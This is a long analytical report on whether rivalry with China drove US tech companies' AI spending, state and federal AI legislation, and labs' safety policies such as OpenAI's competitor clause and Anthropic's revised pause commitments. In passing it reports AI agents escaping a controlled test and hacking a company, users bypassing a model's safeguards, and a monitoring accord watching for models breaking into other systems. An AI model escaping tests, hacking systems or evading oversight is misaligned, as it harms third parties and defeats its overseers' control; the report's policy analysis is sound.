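Fitzgerald counts how often each company mentions superintelligence when it reports its results. In October 2026 the count was zero for both Amazon and Alphabet. The measure is crude and partly a joke, but it suggests that neither company was presenting its spending to shareholders as a race to build superhuman AI first. Jassy did say there was little time, telling investors that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but "that's not the world that we live in".

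### What companies told Washington

China was much more prominent when companies addressed the government. Microsoft announced its $80 billion in *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025), a post by its president, Brad Smith, addressed largely to the incoming Trump administration. The post describes an "essential race with China" to spread each country's technology abroad, and says that the fastest first mover will probably win. Smith asked for more federal research funding, help with exports and no "heavy-handed regulations". He published the post 17 days before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 did not prompt the argument.

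Smith was writing about the same spending that Hood had told investors was a response to demand. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can build data centres for its customers and also believe that doing so benefits America. But Smith cited China mainly as a reason for the government to help, and much less as a reason for Microsoft to invest.

Stargate is OpenAI's data centre project with SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. In *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), OpenAI promises that it will "secure American leadership in AI", protect national security and create hundreds of thousands of jobs, but doesn't name China. According to Futurum's *AI Capex 2026*, by September 2025 the partners had planned about 7 gigawatts of capacity at five sites and had more than $400 billion in commitments for the first three years.

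The Diplomat cited Stargate as an example of race rhetoric winning support for investment. Stargate's announcement lists only the four partners as initial equity investors and no federal money, but the rhetoric certainly won political favour. The Diplomat's better example is Scale AI, which had already received nearly $250 million in Pentagon contracts when it advertised that America must win the AI war.

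Executives may not have told either shareholders or officials their real motive for the spending. They want shareholders to believe that it will be profitable, which gives them a reason to talk about customers, and they want officials to believe that it serves the country. The investor calls still deserve more weight, because shareholders can sue a company that misleads them and can check its claims about demand against later sales.

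### How Chinese models could reduce investment

Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued the opposite on 17 July 2026, the day after K3's release. In a post that onusoz (2026) reproduced in full, Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" and said that they "deter further AI capex".

Interconnects' *Kimi K3* explains how free models could reduce orders for data centres. A company like OpenAI spends heavily on a model and earns the money back by charging well above what the model costs to run. If an almost equally good model is free to download, any cloud provider can offer it for little more than its running costs, and OpenAI has to lower its prices. It then has less profit to put into the next model. Investors also expect smaller profits, so they value the company less and it raises less money. Both effects leave less money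 for data centres.

The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI stood to lose from cheap open models, so Ball was not a neutral observer. But Interconnects, whose author used to build open models and wants more of them, agreed with him on the economics. It said the slowdown would be welcome but too weak to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

The argument applies more to OpenAI and Anthropic than to Amazon or Microsoft. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out that every answer costs money to generate, whether the model is Kimi or Fable. A customer who switches to K3 still needs chips, which an American cloud company can rent out. Demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling it, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing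 the race*. Ball himself doubted that K3 was cheap to run, because it seemed to use many tokens.

Investors were divided over K3's effect on American companies. Constantin reported that Wall Street considered K3 bad for OpenAI and Anthropic but good for everyone else. Yet investors also sold shares in Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, which Morningstar's *Kimi 3.0 Might Be a DeepSeek Moment* judged a mistake. Analysts told Semafor that K3 raised doubts about the American companies' "frenetic" spending. The cloud companies still face some risk because AI developers such as OpenAI are among their largest customers and can rent less computing capacity if their profits fall.

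None of this had led the four companies to cut their spending plans by October. If Ball is right, the effect should show first in how much money OpenAI and Anthropic can raise, and later in the cloud companies' budgets.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

The largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after they reported their third-quarter results in late October. According to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, the Financial Times linked the fall to the rising cost of AI. Alphabet's shares fell by 13 per cent and Amazon's by 7. After capital spending, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were together about $45 billion short for the quarter, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. Growth in Alphabet's search business had also slowed, and its AI answers did not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search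 results.

The four companies and Oracle also borrowed $218 billion by issuing bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Bank of America expected the hyperscalers to spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their businesses would bring in.

Microsoft was the only one of the four that still covered its spending from its own cash, and its share price barely changed. But in July, investors worried about K3 had sold Microsoft along with the others. So the October fall looks much more like a reaction to how companies were paying for their data centres than a reaction to Chinese competition.

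Shareholders had begun to want restraint. In Bank of America's November survey, reported by PYMNTS, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Only 16 per cent wanted companies to spend more, the smallest share since May 2020. If companies do cut spending in 2027, shareholder pressure will be a simpler explanation than a fading fear of China.

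### Public money

Officials cite China much more directly as a reason for public spending on AI, but the known sums are small by comparison. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $2.2 billion a day, while the Pentagon's AI request for all of 2024 was $1.8 billion. Even if that request had grown tenfold since, it would equal only about eight days of the companies' spending, and not all of it would be a response to China.

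Some people wanted the government to pay for data centres as well. Ball wrote that while he was in government, supporters of fast AI development had lobbied him for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train models and give them away. Microsoft's Smith, by contrast, argued that the government's main job was to help private companies advance, and that it did not need to match Chinese subsidies.

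The government's help may have mattered more than any federal budget. The Diplomat reported that Trump had removed regulations and promised more energy production to make data centres easier to build. Companies that are short of capacity and waiting for deliveries will build faster if they get permits and electricity sooner. Officials' belief in a race could therefore raise private spending even if no executive shared it. It is hard to say how much it did, because the companies also wanted these changes for ordinary commercial reasons.

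### How much the race explains

R1 probably added at most about $17 billion to the four companies' spending plans in early 2025, the amount by which Alphabet's plan exceeded analysts' expectations. That is 5 per cent of the $318 billion the four companies planned to spend. R1 likely added less than this, since Alphabet had already promised an increase and had customers waiting. K3 had no visible effect on the plans for 2026.

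Timing is less useful for measuring the effect of a belief that people already held. But belief in an arms race was well established in Washington by the time of the 2022 chip controls, and by Vanguard's figures hyperscaler spending then fell slightly, from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023. Spending rose sharply in 2024, after companies had seen from ChatGPT and GPT-4 that they could sell AI. ChatGPT also spread the idea of a race to AGI, so the dates can't fully separate the commercial motive from the desire to win that race.

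If China had no AI industry, Amazon and Microsoft would still have more customers than they could serve, and Meta would still be behind Google. Belief in a race with China probably accounts for a few per cent of these companies' spending, and perhaps for more of Stargate's, since its founders promoted it partly as a national security project. Cheap Chinese models may eventually reduce spending by more than this belief adds, by cutting into the profits that pay for the data centres.

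## The China argument in US law-making

Technology executives seldom cited China to investors as a reason for spending, but opponents of AI regulation have cited it to lawmakers for years. Their race argument is that lawmakers must reject a safety rule or a slowdown because China would gain from it. The argument did not become more successful as Chinese models drew closer to American ones. Opponents of regulation got most of what they wanted in 2024 and early 2025, when well-informed Americans still thought their country was years ahead, and lost several important fights after that.

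### Who used the argument

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified before the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. According to Transformer, he warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

Transformer's history draws heavily on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a research paper that the history's author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. The paper traces how technology companies used the race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. This method can show who used the argument, when, and what they wanted, but not whether a decision would have gone the other way without it. The researchers also have a position in the dispute. One of them edits Transformer,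 whose main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, also funds work on catastrophic risks. The history names that foundation among the groups that seem to have shaped Biden's chip policy.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) takes a narrower sample, the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, and sorts what people said by theme. Industry witnesses frequently invoked national rivalry. IBM's Christina Montgomery asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI but not for the technology itself. Speakers also cited China as an example of heavy regulation that America should not copy. These two arguments are hard to reconcile, because if Chinese rules are so burdensome, American companies can accept some rules of their own without falling behind.

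The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the arms race story a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them government backing. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". There is at least one counterexample to her claim.

### California's SB 1047

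California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers to test very large models for catastrophic risks before releasing them, which Transformer describes as a first for an American proposal. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had paid for a website opposing the bill, which asked Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

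Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous, so the law might give the public a false sense of security. He did not give China as a reason for the veto.

He had political reasons to hesitate as well. Google, Meta and OpenAI, all based in California, opposed the bill, and so did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Some of them may have worried about China, but a governor could have vetoed the bill solely to protect the state's most valuable industry.

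### Biden's order and the Action Plan

President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. A week later, David Sacks cited R1 to defend the decision. But the Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, so Trump would almost certainly have revoked it without R1. He would probably have revoked it even without concern about China, since he revoked dozens of Biden's other orders on the same day.

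Three days later Trump told his staff to write an AI Action Plan, and the government invited comments. OpenAI's submission in March mentions China more than 30 times and, by Transformer's reading, in every policy proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the submission's warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI cited China as a reason to build data centres faster, to use more AI in government and to loosen copyright rules on training data. The copyright request is the clearest case of OpenAI giving a new reason for something it already wanted, because publishers were already suing it and it needed the rule whatever China did.

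America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by stating that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It calls for removing regulatory barriers, approving AI infrastructure faster and buying more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon. It also tells federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to send money.

OpenAI got much of what it had asked for, though the Plan did not address copyright. It is hard to credit OpenAI's submission with this, because the government received more than 10,000 comments and the people who wrote the Plan needed little persuading. Transformer lists their industry ties: David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI; his colleague Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz; and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon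 and Meta had each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Given these ties and its general dislike of regulation, the administration would probably have written a similar domestic programme even without a foreign rival.

The race in the Plan is mainly the commercial one, which America wins if the world adopts its chips, software and standards. Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction". The Plan also asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and called for research on controlling AI systems and for checks on orders of synthetic DNA. Fear of hostile states helps to justify all of these measures, so even here belief in a rival encouraged caution as well as competition.

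Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Plan appeared. A Chinese participant remarked that its first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but Rendall and colleagues similarly worry that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the American story becomes widely accepted.

### The attempts to block state laws

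With no general federal AI law, states began to write their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. According to Abiri, supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without this moratorium. That month the Senate commerce committee, chaired by the Republican Ted Cruz, held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race".

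On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, at a time when the China argument should have been especially persuasive. R1 was less than six months old, the perceived gap between US and Chinese AI had never been smaller, and the proposal's supporters had relied heavily on competition with China to justify it.

The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they saw that they would lose. The coalition that defeated them had motives largely unrelated to China. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, had objected to losing their powers. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect children online and her state's musicians, whose voices Tennessee law protects from AI imitation. Many Republicans evidently cared more about states' rights than about the AI race.

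The companies continued to cite China in opposing state AI laws. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, said that a "patchwork" of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. Transformer reports that it opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In December 2025, after another attempt in Congress to block state AI laws had failed, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money. The order, which cited a race with adversaries, could not itself repeal state laws.

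Meanwhile two of the most important states, California and New York, enacted AI safety laws. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December, within days of Trump's order. It also requires developers to publish safety plans, and it gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident.

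Newsom vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 when China seemed years behind and signed another, SB 53, when it seemed months behind, the reverse of what the race argument implies. But he may simply have preferred a milder bill, since SB 53 relies on disclosure and leaves out the demands in SB 1047 that companies had fought hardest. The race argument did not stop SB 53, though it may have helped to make the bill milder, along with the companies' other arguments.

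In a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), only 16 per cent would bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress does, and another 20 per cent would let them set their own rules indefinitely. Support for a bar was only slightly higher among Republicans, at 20 per cent.

### Would deregulation keep America ahead?

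Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the policy behind these efforts the "Regulation Sacrifice". In its pure form, the policy assumes that no safety gain from oversight, however large, could make up for the security a country loses if its AI companies are delayed by even a month. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that the arms race is real and tests whether deregulation would deliver the promised security, which depends on three assumptions.

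One assumption behind the argument is that a lead gained by deregulating would last. Abiri replies that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. That figure comes from people's votes on chatbots' answers, a measure on which good models score close together. Estimates from 2026 that measure the gap in months put the American lead at roughly four to eight months. American developers have kept this short lead for years by advancing as fast as their pursuers.

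Delay also matters more when the lead is short. A rule that held back each American release by two weeks would use up about a tenth of a lead of four to eight months, and a six-month approval process could use up all of it. These delays matter less in a race to AGI, since a company can usually keep using a model for its own research while it waits for permission to sell it.

Abiri also disputes the assumption that regulation slows innovation much, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. But most of the relevant research concerns environmental regulation. One review of that research found generally small effects on competitiveness. Whether the same is true of frontier AI depends on the rule. Publishing a safety plan, as SB 53 requires, costs a company with billions in revenue almost nothing, but needing a licence for every new model could be expensive.

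The last assumption is that going faster without safeguards makes a country safer overall. Abiri argues that deregulation harms the country that adopts it, along with others, over three periods taken from Dario Amodei's 2023 testimony. In the near term, it leaves cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation unchecked. In the medium term, it makes biological weapons easier for small groups to design. In the long term, it removes the tools for keeping AGI under human control.

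A good objection to Abiri's argument is that American law does not bind Chinese developers. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 and use it to attack American networks, whatever rules Anthropic and OpenAI follow. A weaker version of the argument still holds. The models most capable of such attacks in 2026 were American, so rules about their release could still give defenders some months to repair their software.

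Abiri is also a little unfair to opponents of SB 1047. Most claimed that this particular bill would do more harm than good, and few would have agreed that avoiding a month's delay matters more than any reduction in risk, however large.

### The reply that the threat is real

Transformer accepts that some people who make the race argument are true believers with legitimate concerns. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes their view as the dominance doctrine, which holds that a short lead in AGI could become decisive. In this view, the leader would use its AI to develop weapons and defences, such as drone swarms or a nearly perfect missile shield, that would let it disarm every rival with little loss to itself.

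People who believe the dominance doctrine have to care who is ahead, and many of them believed it before there was a bill to oppose. But conviction is hard to tell apart from financial interest. In a pitch to investors quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Anthropic was applying the doctrine to commercial rivals to raise money. By the autumn of 2026, Chinese developers had not fallen too far behind to catch up.

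The danger of theft does not depend on the doctrine. *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (Lohn, 2026), given to the USCC in April, described several reasons for China to steal from American AI companies. Anthropic had not released Mythos, so China could learn what it could do only by stealing it. Companies with such models also hold lists of thousands of newly discovered software flaws, which any intelligence service would want. Stolen weights or training methods would help Chinese industry and undercut American sales.

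If all this is right, lawmakers have a reason to impose some rules, because a company that leaves its models easy to steal risks giving away the lead that deregulation is supposed to protect. The dominance doctrine also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence can control it, so its believers have their own reasons to want proof of control before anyone builds it. Amodei holds much of the doctrine and has mostly cited China to argue for chip controls. The race argument against a safety rule depends on the further claim that the delay it causes outweighs the protection it provides, which people making the argument seldom tried to quantify.

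### When fear of China favoured restriction

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to take two of America's best models off the market. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order, received on 12 June, required the company to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer.

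Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government said Amazon's method of bypassing these safeguards gave users Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic called the methods simple and said that other public models had similar weaknesses. On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls altogether.

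Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse such models, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. So the belief that China is a dangerous rival led to more caution with American models, although the race argument would have been a reason for less. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the order, and the export controls stayed in place for another two weeks.

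The government got commitments from Anthropic in return for lifting them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing future models, and report malicious activity. He also said publicly that the review would strengthen American leadership in AI. Competition may have hastened the decision, but customers' complaints and the talks with Anthropic are enough to explain it.

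OpenAI objected to the limits on GPT-5.6's first release because of who chose the customers. Sam Altman said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers".

These restrictions came before Kimi K3. When K3 appeared in July, David Sacks blamed American regulation for the narrowing gap, but the government became more restrictive in some respects.

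### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI.) IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for attempts by the models to break into other systems.
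- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside does the same.
- A committee of independent board members oversees the whole process and receives the reports.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Reuters reported in December that the companies were to have the internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of that month, and that minimum standards were due by 31 January 2027.

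Trump still believed in a race. At the signing he said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and added that there would probably be no second place. He also turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported. Brockman signed for OpenAI, a year after he helped launch a fund to oppose policies that might favour China.

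So a president and a company that both believed in the race accepted new safety commitments while Chinese models were closer to American ones than before. The most obvious cause was alarming news that summer. OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company, and AI researchers were resigning in public. Elections were also five weeks away. Belief in the race may explain why the commitments were voluntary, though Trump disliked regulation in general and the companies preferred to write their own rules.

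By early December, members of Congress had put forward three much stronger proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main features |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Evaluations and power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards |
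| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of these bills is law. The SAFE AI Act, the most ambitious, has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but a bill would still need Trump's signature. Trump said in November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. These bills will test the race argument harder than the accord did, because a legal duty to wait for approval causes delays that a board committee does not.

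### What voters say about speed and safety

Pollsters asked Americans to choose between safety and staying ahead both before and after DeepSeek released R1. TIME published a June 2024 survey of 1,040 people by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates a more cautious path. Reuters and Ipsos gave 1,277 adults a similar choice in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

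| Poll | Caution | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, June 2024 | "Taking a careful controlled approach" by preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use | Moving "as fast as possible" so that America has extremely powerful AI before any other country | 75 per cent of Democrats and 75 per cent of Republicans chose caution |
| TIME, June 2024 | Using America's advantage to stop any country from building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and testing | Building powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage | 50 to 23 per cent for caution |
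| The Straits Times, September 2026 | Ensuring that AI is developed safely and responsibly | Staying ahead of the rest of the world | 73 to 23 per cent for caution |

The questions are worded too differently for these numbers to show a trend. The 2024 questions made caution attractive by presenting it as a defence against terrorists or a way to use America's lead, and the 2026 question did not name China. Still, if R1 and its successors had turned the public towards racing, some sign of it should have appeared by September 2026. Instead, the cautious option won by 50 points.

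Most Americans want to beat China if they can do so without a trade-off. In the same week as the Reuters poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most people wanted AI development to slow down and that most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. These goals are compatible if China slows down too, or if the American lead is large enough that the United States can slow down and stay ahead. When forced to choose, most people would give up some of the lead.

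In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that Americans were three times as likely to say that China was more advanced in AI as to say that the United States was, although many were unsure. Every careful test that year found that the United States was ahead. Only 43 per cent of respondents considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. RAND's headline *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* suggests stronger feelings, so the answer depends partly on the question. Even so, although many Americans believe that China is ahead, the public has not demanded a race regardless of the consequences.

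*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September 2026. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. Republicans cared more about competing than Democrats did. A science teacher in Utah who took the poll told the reporters that she didn't see why America had to do something just because China was doing it.

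None of these polls isolates the effect of mentioning China. A pollster could do that by describing the same safety rule to two random halves of a sample and adding a warning about China for one half. The AI Policy Institute came closest in June 2026, when it asked about federal oversight in eight ways and found support between 59 and 78 per cent. But the proposals changed along with the wording, and the institute did not label any of the eight as being about a race with China.

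Public opinion alone can't explain why caution did better in 2026. The 2024 survey had already found large majorities in both parties favoring caution, a few months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Trump repealed Biden's order. By 2026, voters had seen AI agents break into a real company, and candidates were campaigning on AI. This gave politicians a reason to act on a widely held but weak preference they could previously ignore, even though Chinese models were closer behind American ones.

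## Company safety rules and release schedules

American law required very little safety testing of AI models in 2025 and 2026, so the leading developers mostly followed rules they had written themselves and could rewrite when a rival came close. OpenAI reportedly cut its testing time, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all made some of their safety promises depend on what competitors do. Most of this is hard to attribute to China, because the companies seldom said which competitors they meant and their closest competitors were American. In August and September 2026, when Chinese models were about as close to American ones as they had ever been, OpenAI announced two pauses in training for safety reasons.

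### Earlier releases and shorter tests

Eight days after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* said he probably meant o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had already unveiled. OpenAI released a small version, o3-mini, three days after the promise, but this was in line with Altman's December estimate of around the end of January. He had expected the full o3 to follow shortly afterwards, but it didn't come out until mid-April. OpenAI may have brought forward some smaller products, but neither o3-mini nor o3 came early.

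There is better evidence that OpenAI hurried its testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving safety testers only days, sometimes less than a week, to examine a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester who thought this was the time to be "more cautious, not less". Some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as its models helping with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that safety was still a priority, and pointed to its automated tools and its tests of nearly finished models.

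Accounts of the report differ on which competitors OpenAI was worried about. City AM wrote of a "global AI arms race", but the rivals it named were Google, Meta and xAI, all American. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) attributed the cuts in testing time to competition from open-weight models, particularly DeepSeek's. Neither offers evidence of what OpenAI's managers were thinking. The comparison with GPT-4 covers two years in which several American companies caught up with OpenAI, so much of the fall in testing time could have happened before DeepSeek became well known.

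A change in how companies build models explains part of the cut in testing time, without reference to competition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, notes that reasoning methods had made it possible to improve models with less new training and so to release them more often. OpenAI therefore wanted automated tests that could keep up with "a faster cadence", with deeper checks from time to time. A developer can spend six months testing a model if it releases one about once a year, but not if it replaces each model after four months. OpenAI could have chosen to release models less often, but competition was a good reason not to.

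The pressure on testers had not eased by July 2026. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) attributed this pressure to the pace of development and the soaring cost of computing power, while the models' abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI published its revised framework on 15 April 2025, within days of the Financial Times report. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds in each area. A model with "High" capability could significantly increase an existing danger, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could create a new kind of danger, and needs safeguards even during development.

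The revision also added a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", as OpenAI put it in its announcement. The reasoning is that once a dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere, OpenAI's own precautions can do less to keep the world safe. The company would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It could then lower its safeguards only if it

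- judged that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- said publicly that it was making the change, and
- kept its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and shared information to prove it.

Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew particular criticism, including from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The conditions are fairly strict as written, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met most of them. If two companies each promise to stay slightly safer than the other's worst release, both could still end up with weak safeguards.

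The framework does not name any rival or country. DeepSeek fitted the description in one respect, because it published its models' weights and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The same was true of Meta, which also published its weights.

The clause also fits poorly when the other developer trails OpenAI by several months. If that developer released a model with High hacking ability and poor safeguards, OpenAI could in principle relax its rules for its own High models, including more capable ones. But OpenAI would have to argue that this added no meaningful risk, which gets harder the further ahead its own model is. It could justify the change much more easily if the careless developer were an American company level with OpenAI.

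Kimi K3 came close to the situation the clause describes. In government tests in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from attacking a simulated network. OpenAI tightened its own safeguards the following month, and its announcement did not mention the clause.

Google DeepMind had taken a similar position in February 2025, when it revised its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, since they would do little good if only one company adopted them, and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. This is vaguer than OpenAI's clause because it lists no conditions. Google DeepMind named no competitor either. It published the revision two weeks after R1's release, which is very little time for a large company to rewrite a safety policy in response to a competitor.

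### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made the firmest commitment. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, tied each level of AI capability to a set of required safeguards. Regardless of what anyone else did, the policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (as quoted by PC Gamer) if its models advanced faster than it could put those safeguards in place.

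The third version took effect on 24 February 2026, and many news outlets reported that the promise was gone. In fact Anthropic replaced it with a much narrower one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits to the industry-wide standards on its own. An appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors" keeps a duty to delay in two situations:

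- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every company with such a model, or close to having one, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

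For now, Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" only if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Below that level, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections and publish regular risk reports, but does not specifically commit to pausing. If a competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. The July 2026 version of the policy still contained the appendix.

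Anthropic's promise to delay when clearly ahead closely matches the role of the leader's margin in *Racing to the Precipice*, because Anthropic will be as careful as necessary while it has a lead and may stop being so careful when it loses that lead. Chinese competition makes no difference to this promise as long as OpenAI or Google is close behind. It could matter more to the other promise, because a single careless company near the frontier releases Anthropic from that duty. Anthropic itself judges whether a developer four to eight months behind will "soon" have a highly capable model.

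An Anthropic executive explained the revision to TIME by saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic did not name the competitors in either statement. It argues in the policy that if one company paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace. But it also says that "this situation has not yet arisen", so by its own account Anthropic made the change as a precaution against future rivals, not in response to anything DeepSeek or Moonshot had done.

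In its longer explanation, Anthropic (2026) put less weight on rivals and described two problems that it would face even without competitors. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. Second, some of the safeguards for later levels looked impossible for one company to put in place alone. RAND had concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

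The last reason was that governments had not turned voluntary policies like Anthropic's into rules for everyone, as the company had hoped. Anthropic complained that policy had instead shifted towards "AI competitiveness and economic growth". This is probably the best argument that China influenced the revision, though indirectly. American officials used the race with China to justify light regulation, and without regulation Anthropic could not count on its competitors being held to the same standard. But China's influence was limited, because the Trump administration disliked regulation anyway.

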